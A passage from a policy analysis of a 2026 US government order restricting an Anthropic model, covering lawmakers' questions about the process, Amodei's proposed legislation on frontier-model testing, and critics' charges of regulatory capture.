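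Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June with 12 questions about the order. Their letter, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), doesn't propose a law. But the questions give a good idea of what a proper process would have to settle:

- Who tested the model, and what did they find?
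- Do other models have the same ability, including open ones, and did the government test them all against the same standard?
- When did officials first tell the developer about their concerns, and did they explain the facts and give it a chance to fix the problem?
- What would the developer have to do to get the restriction lifted, how long would that take, and who would decide?

The members asked for answers by 26 June and offered to arrange a classified meeting, so officials would not have had to reveal a dangerous technique in public. Kessler's testimony in July included no test results or criteria.

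Critics of a formal process can object that attackers won't wait for it to finish. This is a serious problem for rules that take months to apply, but some of the technical work is quick. On the day of the order, Anthropic said it had already confirmed that other public models could match the reported results. Government testers with the same report could presumably have checked this within days, though harder flaws would have taken longer to test.

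A rule based on measured severity also needs a scale that people trust, and so far the main candidate is a draft by the company whose model was withdrawn. Kessler raised a more basic objection, telling the committee that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". Officials would lose some flexibility under published criteria, and a developer might learn to pass the test without making its model safer. But officials already have to judge severity, and keeping their criteria private doesn't make those judgements more accurate.

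### Amodei's November proposals

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation for the developers of the most advanced models. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. He argues that the risk of someone using AI for a cyberattack depends on which safeguards developers choose and how they test them, and that the law may have to require developers to hold a model back.

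These proposals mostly concern how companies develop and test models, so they would address bypasses mainly by helping to find more of them before release. Evaluators inside the company could also give the government its own evidence when someone later reports a jailbreak.

Critics object that the rules would favour Anthropic. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports an unfavourable reception outside the company, and The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asks who would benefit most. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg*, Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company has bent regulation to serve its own interests. He had made the same charge in October 2025, accusing Anthropic of a strategy "based on fear-mongering", as Herrera and Nolan recount.

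The objection doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. Risk assessments and resident evaluators cost money, and Anthropic, which raised $65 billion in one funding round before the order, can afford them more easily than a new competitor. A company with a large safety team will probably also have more influence over how the tests work. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, which a critic could take as a sign that the established companies expect to do well under such rules.

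Amodei's supporters can reply that rules for the most advanced developers don't affect a small company until it builds a comparable model. The waiting period would also hurt the leading developers most, and Anthropic is one of them. This reply is weaker if the threshold is too low, because cheap models from small companies will then fall under rules written for large companies.

Leaving the decision to officials could favour established companies too. Without published criteria, a company's access to the market can depend on its relations with them. Anthropic got its models back after sending senior technical staff to Washington and negotiating for more than two weeks, which a small developer might not have been able to do.
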